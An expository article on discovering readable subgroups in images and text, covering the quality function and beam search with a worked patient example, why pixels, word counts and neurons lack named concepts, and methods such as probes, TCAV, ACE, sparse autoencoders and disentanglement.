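# Finding high-level semantic concepts in images and text without hand-built features

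## Subgroup discovery and the features it needs

Subgroup discovery is a data-mining technique for finding groups of items with an unusual outcome and describing each group by a short, readable rule. For example, it might show from hospital records that women under 30 respond to a treatment far more often than patients in general. Willi Klösgen and Stefan Wrobel introduced the technique in the 1990s. Analysts use it to explore data and generate hypotheses. Atzmueller's 2015 review, *Subgroup Discovery*, gives medical and technical work as its best-known applications.

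Subgroup discovery needs columns with meaningful names, such as "sex" and "age". Unstructured data, such as photographs, articles and recordings, has no such columns. Yet the groups people want to find in it are often easy to describe, such as X-rays with a visible pacemaker on which a diagnostic model errs, or headlines that express shock and attract clicks. "Visible pacemaker" and "expresses shock" are concepts, meaning properties that people can recognise as present, absent or present to some degree in an item. The difficulty is identifying such concepts from pixels and words without building a detector for each one by hand.

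### The parts of a subgroup search

*Subgroup Discovery in Unstructured Data* (Arab, Lu and colleagues, 2022) defines subgroup discovery by a dataset, a space of candidate descriptions, a target variable and a quality function.

The dataset is a set of items with a value in every column. A selector is a yes-or-no test on one item, such as "sex = female" or "age under 30". A column of categories yields one selector per category, but for a numeric column somebody has to choose cut-offs. Goldsmith, Boley and colleagues (2016), in *Uncovering structure-property relationships of materials by subgroup discovery*, clustered the values in each column and cut midway between neighbouring clusters, so that a selector would include or exclude nearly identical materials together. A subgroup description joins one or more selectors with "and". Its coverage is the fraction of all items that satisfy it.

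The target variable is the outcome whose unusual values the search should explain. If it is a yes-or-no matter, the fraction of a subgroup's items for which it is true is the subgroup's target share. The quality function then combines size and unusualness into one number for ranking the candidates. Arab and colleagues give its traditional form:

$$Q(P) = \left(\frac{n_P}{N}\right)^{\alpha} (\tau_P - \tau_{\text{all}})$$

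Here $n_P$ is the number of items that description $P$ covers, $N$ is the number in the dataset, $\tau_P$ is the mean of the target variable inside the subgroup (the target share if the target is yes-or-no), and $\tau_{\text{all}}$ is the mean over the whole dataset. The first factor is the coverage raised to a power α, usually between 0 and 1. Without it, the search would tend to select single items, since any one patient who responded to treatment forms a group with a target share of 100%. The formula gives higher scores to groups with a high target mean; an analyst who also wants to find groups with a low one can use the absolute difference.

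Twelve invented patients are enough to see it work.

| Patient | Sex | Age | Smoker | Responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | female | 24 | no | yes |
| 2 | female | 27 | no | yes |
| 3 | female | 22 | no | yes |
| 4 | female | 45 | no | yes |
| 5 | female | 51 | no | no |
| 6 | female | 38 | yes | no |
| 7 | male | 25 | no | no |
| 8 | male | 29 | no | no |
| 9 | male | 21 | yes | no |
| 10 | male | 62 | no | no |
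| 11 | male | 47 | yes | no |
| 12 | male | 33 | yes | no |

Four of the twelve patients responded, so the overall share is 0.333. With α at 0.5, the score uses the square root of the coverage. "Female" covers six patients, of whom four responded, and scores √0.5 × (0.667 − 0.333) = 0.236. "Under 30" also covers six, of whom three responded, and scores √0.5 × (0.5 − 0.333) = 0.118. The conjunction "female and under 30" covers only three patients, but all three responded, and it scores √0.25 × (1 − 0.333) = 0.333. It covers half as many patients as "female" but has twice the deviation, so it scores higher at this α.

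At α = 1, "female" (0.5 × 0.333) and the conjunction (0.25 × 0.667) both score 0.167. At α = 0, size doesn't count, so patient 1 alone scores as high as the three young women together. Atzmueller lists α = 1 as weighted relative accuracy and α = 0.5 as a simplified binomial function, while α = 0 gives the same ranking as lift, the ratio of the subgroup's share to the overall share.

No value of α is correct. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, argue that any single score fixes one trade-off between size and deviation, usually without anyone having chosen it. They add that weighting by size does not make a noisy estimate less noisy. In a simulation, they compared a subgroup that really deviated and covered 8% of the data with a larger one that covered 15% and was drawn entirely from the background. With 30 items in the smaller subgroup,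 a size-weighted score still ranked the spurious one first in more than 20% of trials. (Their score used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, in place of the difference in means.) They recommend setting a minimum size and finding the subgroup above it that deviates most.

### Beam search on the same table

The three columns of the patient table give six selectors if the age column is split once, at 30. Six selectors form only 64 combinations, many of them contradictory, and a computer can score them all. But each additional selector doubles the number of combinations, so a hundred selectors allow about 10³⁰. *SubROC* (2025), a paper on finding subgroups where a classifier performs unusually, calls this exponential growth the computational challenge of the field.

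Beam search is a shortcut, arguably the most common one according to Proença, Grünwald and colleagues (2021), in *Robust subgroup discovery*. The analyst sets a beam width, which is the number of descriptions to keep after each round, and a maximum depth, which is the largest number of selectors in a description. Let both be 2. In the first round the search scores every selector by itself:

| Selector | Patients | Responders | Quality (α = 0.5) |
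|---|---|---|---|
| female | 6 | 4 | 0.236 |
| non-smoker | 8 | 4 | 0.136 |
| under 30 | 6 | 3 | 0.118 |
| 30 or over | 6 | 1 | −0.118 |
| smoker | 4 | 0 | −0.192 |
| male | 6 | 0 | −0.236 |

It keeps "female" and "non-smoker" and discards the other four. In the second round it extends each survivor by every other selector. Seven of the resulting pairs cover at least one patient. "Female and under 30" comes first with 0.333, "female and non-smoker" second with 0.301, and "non-smoker and under 30" a distant third with 0.172. The search has now reached its maximum depth and returns the winner. (A third round would have gained nothing, because the three young women are all non-smokers already.)

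The search dropped "under 30" after the first round but still found the best pair because it had kept "female". It will not always find the best pair. If the drug had worked only for young women and older men, in equal numbers, neither sex nor age alone would have shown any deviation, and the search could easily have dropped both before trying them together.

Proença and colleagues name two further weaknesses of ranking subgroups one by one, and both appear in this example. First, the top-ranked descriptions tend to be near-copies of one another. Here, the five non-smoking women include all three of the young women. Second, some subgroups rank highly by chance. For three patients picked in advance, the chance that all three are among the four responders is 1 in 55, but the search scored thirteen descriptions, which makes such a result less surprising.

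Exact algorithms that safely skip parts of the search space can replace beam search, as can methods that learn a rule by gradient descent, but their rules still only join conditions with "and". Yang and colleagues prove that if the data divide into regions within which the outcome behaves uniformly, a best subgroup above a given size consists of whole regions plus at most part of one more. Describing such a union usually requires "or", so a search limited to "and" will generally miss it.

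### Where pixels and words fall short

Recent methods still start from a table. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) uses gradient descent to find subgroups in which two populations differ unusually much or unusually little. In heart disease records, the method found that men and women had similarly high rates of disease among younger people with high cholesterol and a high maximum heart rate. A doctor can discuss this finding immediately because every term in it already had a meaning before the search. In materials science, choosing the features took longer. Goldsmith and colleagues found a rule that uses the radii of certain atomic orbitals to sort 79 of 82 semiconductor compounds into the right crystal structure, but physicists had by then been working for more than four decades on which atomic properties to look at.

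A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels can be treated as a table row with 12,288 columns, one for each of the three colour values at each pixel. One cut-off per column gives about 24,600 selectors and about 300 million pairs of them. Searching these takes computing time, but the bigger problem is that a pixel selector has no clear meaning. In a photograph of a face, "the red value at row 20, column 31 is low" may be true because the person has dark hair, because a shadow falls there, or because the face sits slightly to the left and the pixel belongs to the background. Arab and colleagues say that single pixels are not informative enough to use in a rule. A pixel selector can even score well, for instance when one hospital's scanner stamps a mark in the corner of every image, but a reader still could not tell from the rule what the group has in common.

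Joining neighbouring pixels into patches helps with things that sit in one place but fails for properties that have no single location. Arab and colleagues give the example of age in a portrait, which alters the whole face, including the skin, hair and outline of the jaw, so no single patch represents it. They find the same difficulty in time series, where a trend or seasonal rhythm belongs to the whole curve.

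Text looks more promising because words already have meaning, so people can at least understand a selector such as "contains the phrase 'oil companies'". Political scientists and economists have used such selectors extensively. Chicago Booth's *How to Talk Like a Democrat (or a Republican)* describes a study of speeches in the US Congress that ignored grammar and word order and counted 723,198 different two-word phrases, which were spoken 271 million times in total. In an earlier analysis of this kind, "oil companies" came out as a Democratic phrase. But Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* that the phrase alone doesn't show whether the speaker is praising or attacking the companies. They found that criticism of oil companies or the industry's practices was characteristic of Democratic speeches.

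They also measured how much the phrase counts miss. A model predicted a speaker's party from the counts of 300 partisan phrases with an AUC of 0.61. (The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random pair of speeches, one from each party, in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5.) Adding 33 properties stated in full, like the one about criticism, raised the AUC to 0.74. The gap probably overstates the weakness of counting, since word counts could cover more than these 300 phrases. Still, 28 of the 33 properties remained predictive after the model accounted for the phrases.

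Some of the loss is grammatical, and a longer list of single words would not prevent it. "Terrorists threaten American troops" and "American troops threaten terrorists" have identical word counts but, as Ash, Gauthier and Widmer (2021) note in *Relatio*, opposite meanings.

### Hand-built features and their price

For decades, people worked around this by designing measurements of the data, called hand-built features, to supply the missing columns. For images, these included edge detectors, which compare the brightness on either side of a point, and texture descriptors, which count how often small patterns of light and dark recur. For text, they included word counts and dictionaries of words that express a sentiment or belong to a subject. Each feature adds a column to the table, and subgroup discovery can then proceed as it did with the patients.

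How well this worked depended on how well people could guess what to measure. In 2002 Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, in *Thumbs up?*, asked two graduate students in computer science to list words that would separate favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The lists looked sensible, with words such as "dazzling", "brilliant", "awful" and "boring". On 1,400 reviews, half of each kind, counting the listed words classified 58% correctly with one student's list and 64% with the other's, against 50% for guessing. The first list left three quarters of the reviews tied, mostly because they contained none of its words. A third list of fourteen items, drawn up after looking at word frequencies in the same reviews, reached 69%. It included "still" and the question mark, which few people would have thought of unprompted. A learning algorithm that used the presence or absence of 16,165 words reached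 82.9%, but its rule was a weighted sum over all of them, which is no use as a description. Some negative reviews also express their criticism entirely in neutral words, as in Pang and colleagues' example, "How could anyone sit through this movie?"

More elaborate features capture more of the meaning but require more decisions. Ash and colleagues use a parser to extract who does what to whom from each sentence, which distinguishes the troops from the terrorists. They had to choose how many groups of similar names and phrases to form, relabel some groups by hand, and discard those about parliamentary procedure. They left the verbs ungrouped because automatic grouping kept putting opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" together. From 17.3 million sentences, they ended up with 1,638 distinct statements.

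Hand-built features rarely carry over to the next problem. *Network representation learning systematic review* (2021) gives the example of disease outbreaks, for which experts write dictionaries of symptoms and medications to find the relevant clinical notes. A dictionary for one disease is of little help with another. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent, observed that much of the effort in applying machine learning went into designing features. For subgroup discovery, hand-built features have a worse drawback than labour, because a description can only contain properties that somebody thought to measure. A technique meant to find surprises can then find them only among those properties.

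### Learned representations

Alternatively, a neural network can learn the columns. An encoder is a function, now usually a trained neural network, that turns an item into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the item's representation or embedding. The encoder that Movva and colleagues used turns a text, whether a headline or a speech, into 1,536 numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists even if they share few words.

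Training an autoencoder is one way to obtain an encoder without labels. An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an input, such as a photograph, into a short list of numbers called latent variables, and the decoder produces an approximate copy of the photograph from that list. Training reduces the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original and the copy. The list is too short to hold every pixel, so a good reconstruction requires it to capture whatever accounts for large differences between photographs, such as the pose of the head or the length of the hair.

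The encoder can use all the pixels to compute each latent variable, so a single number can in principle capture a property spread over the whole face, such as age. A test like "latent 40 is low" is then an ordinary selector, and beam search and the quality function apply to it unchanged. Arab and colleagues took this approach, training an autoencoder specifically to yield good subgroups. But the columns of the new table are numbered rather than named, and the reconstruction error does not depend on whether column 40 corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

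## Why a trained network does not supply named concepts

Networks trained to predict labels have the same limitation as the autoencoder. Arab and colleagues write that deep learning techniques "choose to bypass the problem of concept discovery", because stacked layers and a training procedure called backpropagation make careful feature design unnecessary. This makes training efficient and predictions accurate, but in their view people lose the ability to understand the data and to explain or control the model.

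A network that learns to recognise zebras passes each photograph through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one, and each number is the output of one neuron, also called a unit. The final layer produces a score for "zebra", and a loss function measures how far that score is from the correct answer. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and training adjusts all the weights to reduce it. The photographs come with the label "zebra" but no labels for "stripes" or "hooves", and the loss is the same whether or not any neuron corresponds to those concepts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that standard networks don't require their intermediate representations to be interpretable by humans.

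### Equal predictions from different columns

A line of algebra shows how little the predictions reveal about the columns. Let h be the list of numbers in the last hidden layer, and let the network compute its output as Wh, where W is a matrix of weights. Then for any invertible matrix A,

$$Wh = (WA^{-1})(Ah)$$

A second network with hidden layer Ah and weights WA⁻¹ gives the same output for every input, so testing predictions cannot distinguish the two networks. But if each number in h corresponds to one concept, each number in Ah will usually be a mixture of several.

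For example, let h contain two numbers, one for stripes and one for hooves, and let the output be 3 × stripes + 1 × hooves. If A replaces these numbers with their sum and difference, output weights of 2 and 1 give the same output.

| Animal | Stripes, hooves | Sum, difference | 3 × stripes + 1 × hooves | 2 × sum + 1 × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Tiger | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
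| Horse | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swan | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, the selector "stripes is at least 1" picks out the zebra and the tiger. In the second, no cut-off on a single number picks out just those two, because the tiger and the horse have the same sum, and the zebra and the swan have the same difference. A search could still find the striped animals by combining two selectors, "sum at least 1" and "difference at least 0". But if A mixes hundreds of numbers, each concept is spread over all of them, and a short rule generally can't isolate it.

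More data would not remove the ambiguity. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, describe a theorem about classifiers and language models that predict the next word. With perfect training on unlimited data, every training run would produce the same last hidden layer up to an unknown linear transformation, the A in the equation. They also note that repeated runs may agree on a representation that does not match the factors that generated the data.

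The argument is limited because most networks apply a nonlinear function to each number separately between layers. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if the network first takes the sum and difference of (1, −1), it gets (0, 2), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and undoing the mixture returns (1, −1). A later layer therefore cannot recover the original result simply by undoing A, and the individual axes affect the computation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such axes a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and argue that having one encourages a network to line up properties with neurons but does not guarantee it.

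In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested where the preferred axes come from. In one experiment, a small autoencoder compressed images of handwritten digits into 24 numbers, and Bird applied the nonlinear function along 48 chosen directions instead of to each neuron separately. The representations clustered around some of these directions after training, but not before. They did not line up with the ordinary neurons in any experiment of this kind.

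Two networks may learn the same axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that, for a hard enough task and under certain conditions on the nonlinearities, networks whose adjacent layers match up to a linear map must also match on individual axes, apart from their order and scale. This makes the axes less arbitrary, but people may still have no word for what a shared axis measures.

### More features than neurons

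A network may also need to keep track of far more properties than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues call the resulting arrangement superposition. (They call the properties features, but the network learns these, whereas people design hand-built features.) For example, four neurons could represent six properties of a text if each property activated a different pair of neurons.

| The text contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
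|---|---|---|---|---|
| a city name | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a date | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| program code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a recipe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a greeting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| an insult | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A later layer can recover each property by adding its two neurons, subtracting 1 and applying ReLU. If a text contains a date and none of the other properties, this gives 1 for "date" and 0 for the other five. But if a text contains a city name and an insult, all four neurons are active and the calculation gives 1 for all six properties. This error is called interference. If each property occurs independently in 1% of texts, two or more occur together in only about 0.15% of texts, so interference is rare. If each occurs in half of all texts, that share rises to 89%.

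Neuron 1 now responds to city names, dates and program code, which have nothing obvious in common. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a similar mixture as a typical case and adds that it need not be a training failure. For subgroup discovery, "neuron 1 is high" would be a poor selector. That selector could score well because texts with program code have an unusual outcome, while most of the texts it covers contain only a date or a city name.

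Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks trained on artificial data. They gave a network five properties of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important and discarded the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They considered it very unclear how far these results apply to real networks, but observed that neurons with a single clear meaning seem rare in large language models. Larger representations have much more room for superposition, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

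### Shortcuts in place of the intended concept

Even a neuron with one clear meaning may represent the wrong concept. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned position instead of shape. The moons were also smaller, so counting white pixels would have worked too. Shape, position and pixel count all fitted the training data, and nothing in the labels indicated that shape was the intended rule.

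Geirhos and colleagues call a rule like this a shortcut. One of their real examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could predict reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) still lists hospital markers as a risk, along with differences in image resolution and demographic attributes.

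Discovering the metal token would help an analyst who wants to know where a diagnostic model fails. But someone might mistakenly name a selector "pneumonia" when it tracks the token, because pneumonia and the token occur together in the data.

A network's representation may contain information about which hospital an image came from without the network using it for the diagnosis. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that tried to remove this information from a pathology model's representations. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, close to chance, while the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the information that distinguished the hospitals was therefore unnecessary for recognising the disease.

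### Concepts that can still be read out

A network may still contain concepts. Researchers usually look for them with a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a labelled property from a weighted sum of the numbers in a layer. Elhage and colleagues offer a reason why probes often succeed. Each neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so it can detect a property in one step if the network stores that property along a direction, meaning a fixed combination of neurons.

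If concepts are stored along directions, adding the representations of two concepts should also give the representation of both together. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, added an image network's representations of an elephant and a pink ball. The sum was close to the representation of a picture showing both. The same was true of photographs of a dog and a cat. Ten further examples supported the effect in the network's representations but not in raw pixels.

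In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically for language models. Under certain assumptions, including that a text almost completely determines which concepts apply to it, a model's representation is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of those concepts. But they note that many ways of unmixing it fit equally well. To choose among them, a method needs a further assumption, such as that only a few concepts apply to any one text.

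The evidence is less clear for intermediate layers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns against applying formal results about the last layer to earlier ones, but in experiments, probing and steering for sentiment worked best in the middle layers.

A successful probe can also make a network look better organised than it is. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, generated data from two known quantities and tried to recover them from networks with random, untrained weights. With about 100 neurons, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly, as it did from trained networks. They then reversed the test and predicted the representation from the two quantities. In networks with 1,024 neurons, the quantities explained only about 20% of the variation in the random representation, compared with 78% after ordinary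 training and 99% after training with a strong penalty on large weights. The six pretrained image models in the study had more structure than a random network would, but the tested properties did not dominate their representations.

A probe also requires someone to choose a concept and label examples of it, so it can confirm a guess but cannot be used to find one. "Bypassed" is therefore best understood as "not made explicit", because the information is often in the network but has no column or name of its own.

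### The first attempts to recover concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) took the simplest approach and checked every neuron against a list of 1,197 concepts. It used images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, for colours, textures, materials, objects, parts and scenes. In the image classifiers it studied, a neuron has a value at each location in the picture. For each neuron, it marked the locations where this value was in the neuron's top 0.5% and compared them with the locations of each concept. The score was the area in both sets of locations divided by the area in either. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, a lenient threshold.

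People then judged whether the automatic labels fitted, looking only at neurons that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method could also miss a clear concept that was not on its list.

Bau and colleagues also applied the matrix argument to a real network. They applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of the same layer and reversed it before the next step, which left every prediction unchanged. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The original axes were thus much more meaningful than random ones, as the argument about nonlinearities would suggest, although both gave the same accuracy. In another comparison, the training technique batch normalization raised accuracy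 from 50.0% to 50.5% but substantially reduced the number of detectors.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training used no sentiment labels, but one unit tracked sentiment. A single cut-off on that unit classified film reviews from the website IMDB with 92.30% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.88%. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high value, the network generated mostly favourable reviews, and when they fixed it at a low value, mostly unfavourable ones.

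The sentiment neuron is close to what subgroup discovery needs, a single column with a cut-off and an obvious name. The network learned it without labels, though the researchers needed labelled reviews to find it and set the cut-off. It was also only one concept, and unusually helpful for predicting the next words of a product review. The result does not imply that the other 4,095 units were equally clear.

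Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, dropped the requirement that a concept should have its own neuron. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user define a concept with examples, in one case just 30 pictures from an image search. To test whether stripes matter to a zebra classifier, the user collects striped images and random ones. A linear classifier learns to separate their representations in a chosen layer, and the direction v perpendicular to its boundary becomes the vector for "striped". If g is the zebra score as a function of that layer's representation h(x), the sensitivity of photograph x to stripes is

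$$S(x) = \nabla g(h(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which moving the representation slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. Because even a random set of images yields a vector, Kim and colleagues typically repeated the procedure 500 times with different random images and kept only concepts whose average score differed significantly from 0.5.

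Researchers tested TCAV by training networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, which the networks could use as a shortcut. They varied how often the captions were wrong, then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see whether each had relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these results for the cab and cucumber classes. People who instead looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

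But the vector captures whatever the examples have in common, which may not be what the user had in mind. When Kim and colleagues sorted striped images by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, perhaps because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits and ties.

*ConceptExplainer* (2022) notes that collecting the examples is manual work, and users can test only concepts they have thought of. Hand-built features had the same problem. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) addressed it with a method called ACE. ACE takes 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments at three levels of detail, so that some segments show a texture and others a part or a whole object. It then passes every segment through the network, clusters the resulting representations and removes segments that fit their cluster poorly. Each remaining cluster is a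 candidate concept, and TCAV measures how much it matters to the class.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of a standard image classifier and tested the clusters on about 30 people. Given six image segments, five of them from the same cluster, participants picked out the odd one 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. They found it harder to agree on names. On average, 56% described a cluster with the most common word or a synonym of it. The method also revealed a shortcut: the most important concept for recognising basketball was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Of 50 sampled training images, 48 contained a jersey.

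Unlike Network Dissection and TCAV, ACE needed no labelled examples of concepts. It still needed a classifier trained on labelled classes, and people had to name the clusters. Image segments, like pixel patches, are also poorly suited to representing properties such as age.

According to *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), sparse autoencoders have since become the most widely used tool for this work. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It learns these entries without concept labels, and an entry can combine many neurons. Fel and colleagues propose grouping the entries into blocks because some concepts vary along several directions at once. They used this method to re-examine InceptionV1, an older image classifier in which earlier researchers had identified individual neurons as curve detectors. They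 found that all of these neurons draw on a single continuous structure that represents curves.

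## Deciding what will count as a concept

A sparse autoencoder can return thousands of candidate concepts, and a search over them will always rank some first. People easily see a theme in a handful of images or headlines, so anyone who decides what counts as a concept only after the search will probably accept too many candidates. Writing down the requirements beforehand is safer.

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish features from concepts. A feature is one of the numbers that represent an input. A concept is a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, described in ordinary language, such as "has long hair". A feature is interpretable if its values show whether one particular concept is present. In the face photographs that Arab and colleagues studied, a feature called latent 40 came close to being interpretable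 because it tracked hair length. Latent 79 did not, because it changed both the width of the jaw and, to some degree, the size of the eyes.

Liu and colleagues instead define a concept as a variable, such as tense or sentiment, with several values that people can tell apart. For them "sentiment" is the concept, whereas Peng and colleagues' definition fits "positive sentiment" better. Either usage works, but a selector always needs a particular value, and for a concept that varies by degree, such as hair length, it also needs a cut-off.

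Even if concepts must be familiar, they can still be unexpected answers to a research question. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer. For example, everyone understands surprise, but a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks on a headline.

### Six requirements and their conflicts

A practitioner can fix six requirements before searching:

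1. A person can judge the property on a single item. "Has long hair" passes. "Has longer hair than most people in the collection" fails, because adding photographs could change the answer for an old one.
2. The property may involve the whole input, like age in a portrait or a seasonal rhythm in a time series.
3. People recognise the property. Several people who have only its wording should mostly agree on which items have it, and the practitioner should choose the necessary level of agreement in advance.
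4. The same test finds the same property in new data. Arab and colleagues count a latent variable as low if it lies at least one standard deviation below its mean. If someone recalculated the mean on photographs of army recruits, "low" would correspond to a different length of hair, so the cut-off has to keep its original value.
5. The property keeps its meaning in a conjunction. "Long hair and narrow jaw" should cover the people who have both. If the jaw column also responds to eye size, the rule will cover some people it does not describe.
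6. The property fits among more general and more specific ones. If "tennis racket" comes under "tennis", a photograph that has the first should also count as having the second.

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) also requires completeness, meaning that the concepts together support good predictions. A subgroup search doesn't need completeness, because an accurate description of one unusual group is useful even if the rest of the target variable remains unexplained.

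Some of these requirements conflict. Free combination works best when concepts vary independently, but a hierarchy makes them dependent, because anything that counts as a tennis racket should also count as tennis. Recognisability conflicts with the quality function, which gives a high score to any column that isolates unusual items, whether or not people have a word for it. A cut-off on a matter of degree also creates borderline cases that people will disagree about.

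Correlated concepts cause a further conflict. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from language models, sets two ideals for a concept's representation. It should be complete, meaning that all information relevant to the concept can be recovered from it, and exclusive, meaning that no unrelated information can be. If most of the long-haired people in a set of portraits are women, a representation containing every cue to hair length will also reveal a good deal about sex. Removing the information about sex may also remove useful cues to hair length.

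For subgroup discovery, it makes sense to require that concepts be recognisable and hold up on new data, because a description that fails either test is of no use to a reader. A hierarchy is optional, since a flat list of concepts can still be searched.

### Two explanations of the same photographs

Researchers who work on disentanglement want an algorithm that can find the right columns from the photographs alone. They assume that a few underlying factors, such as hair length and lighting, generate the data, and they want each factor to affect only its own column.

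The simplest case already shows the difficulty. Suppose photographs of faces vary in only two ways, hair length $z_1$ and lightness of skin $z_2$. Both are standard Gaussians (bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1), and they are independent. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of $z_2$ and $z_1$, which is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are again independent standard Gaussians.

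If one decoder draws faces from $z_1$ and $z_2$, a second can therefore draw the same faces from $u_1$ and $u_2$ by first rotating them back. Both decoders produce every possible photograph with the same probability, so even an unlimited supply of photographs could not distinguish them, although the columns of the two decoders lead to different selectors.

| Face | Hair length $z_1$ | Skin lightness $z_2$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
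|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0 | 1.06 | −1.06 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| C | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −2.12 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 0 |

The condition "hair length is at least 1" selects A and C. The condition "$u_1$ is at least 1" selects A, B and D, which share neither long hair nor light skin, and misses C, whose hair is as long as A's. Across the population, only about 53% of the faces with $u_1$ of at least 1 have a hair length of at least 1. That is still well above the 16% among all faces, so someone who looked at a few examples might well name the column "long hair".

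Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is general. Take any two or more independent factors with a probability density. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f that map the possible values of the factors onto themselves, leave their joint distribution unchanged, and satisfy

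$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. In other words, changing any one of the original factors changes all of the new ones. If a representation separates the original factors, it mixes the new ones, and the data cannot show which set is the true one.

The result does not require Gaussian factors. Suppose the two factors are uniform, so their values fill a square. Rotating the square would change its shape, so f can instead replace each value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate the pair, and convert both results back to uniform values by percentile. The new factors fill the same square evenly, and each one mixes both originals.

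The previous section showed that two networks can make identical predictions from different columns. Here the ambiguity remains even without a prediction task, because the photographs fit both accounts. Locatello and colleagues stress that this does not make disentanglement impossible in practice, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit. But the method must then include assumptions that favour some solutions and match the data.

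### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether six existing methods, all based on the variational autoencoder (VAE), had suitable assumptions built in. A VAE's encoder gives each latent variable a mean and a spread instead of a single number, and its training penalises departures from a fixed distribution, typically independent standard Gaussians. Rotating that distribution leaves it unchanged, as in the rotation example. The six methods add or strengthen penalties to encourage separate factors.

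The researchers trained each method at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds on seven datasets, more than 12,000 models in total. The datasets were mainly simple images with known factors, such as the shape, size and position of an object, so the researchers could score every model in six ways. One score, the mutual information gap, is the amount of information the most informative column carries about a factor, minus the amount in the next best column. A large gap would suit a subgroup search, because one column then carries much more information about the factor than any other.

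The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, which often made a run with a poor setting score higher than a run with a good one.

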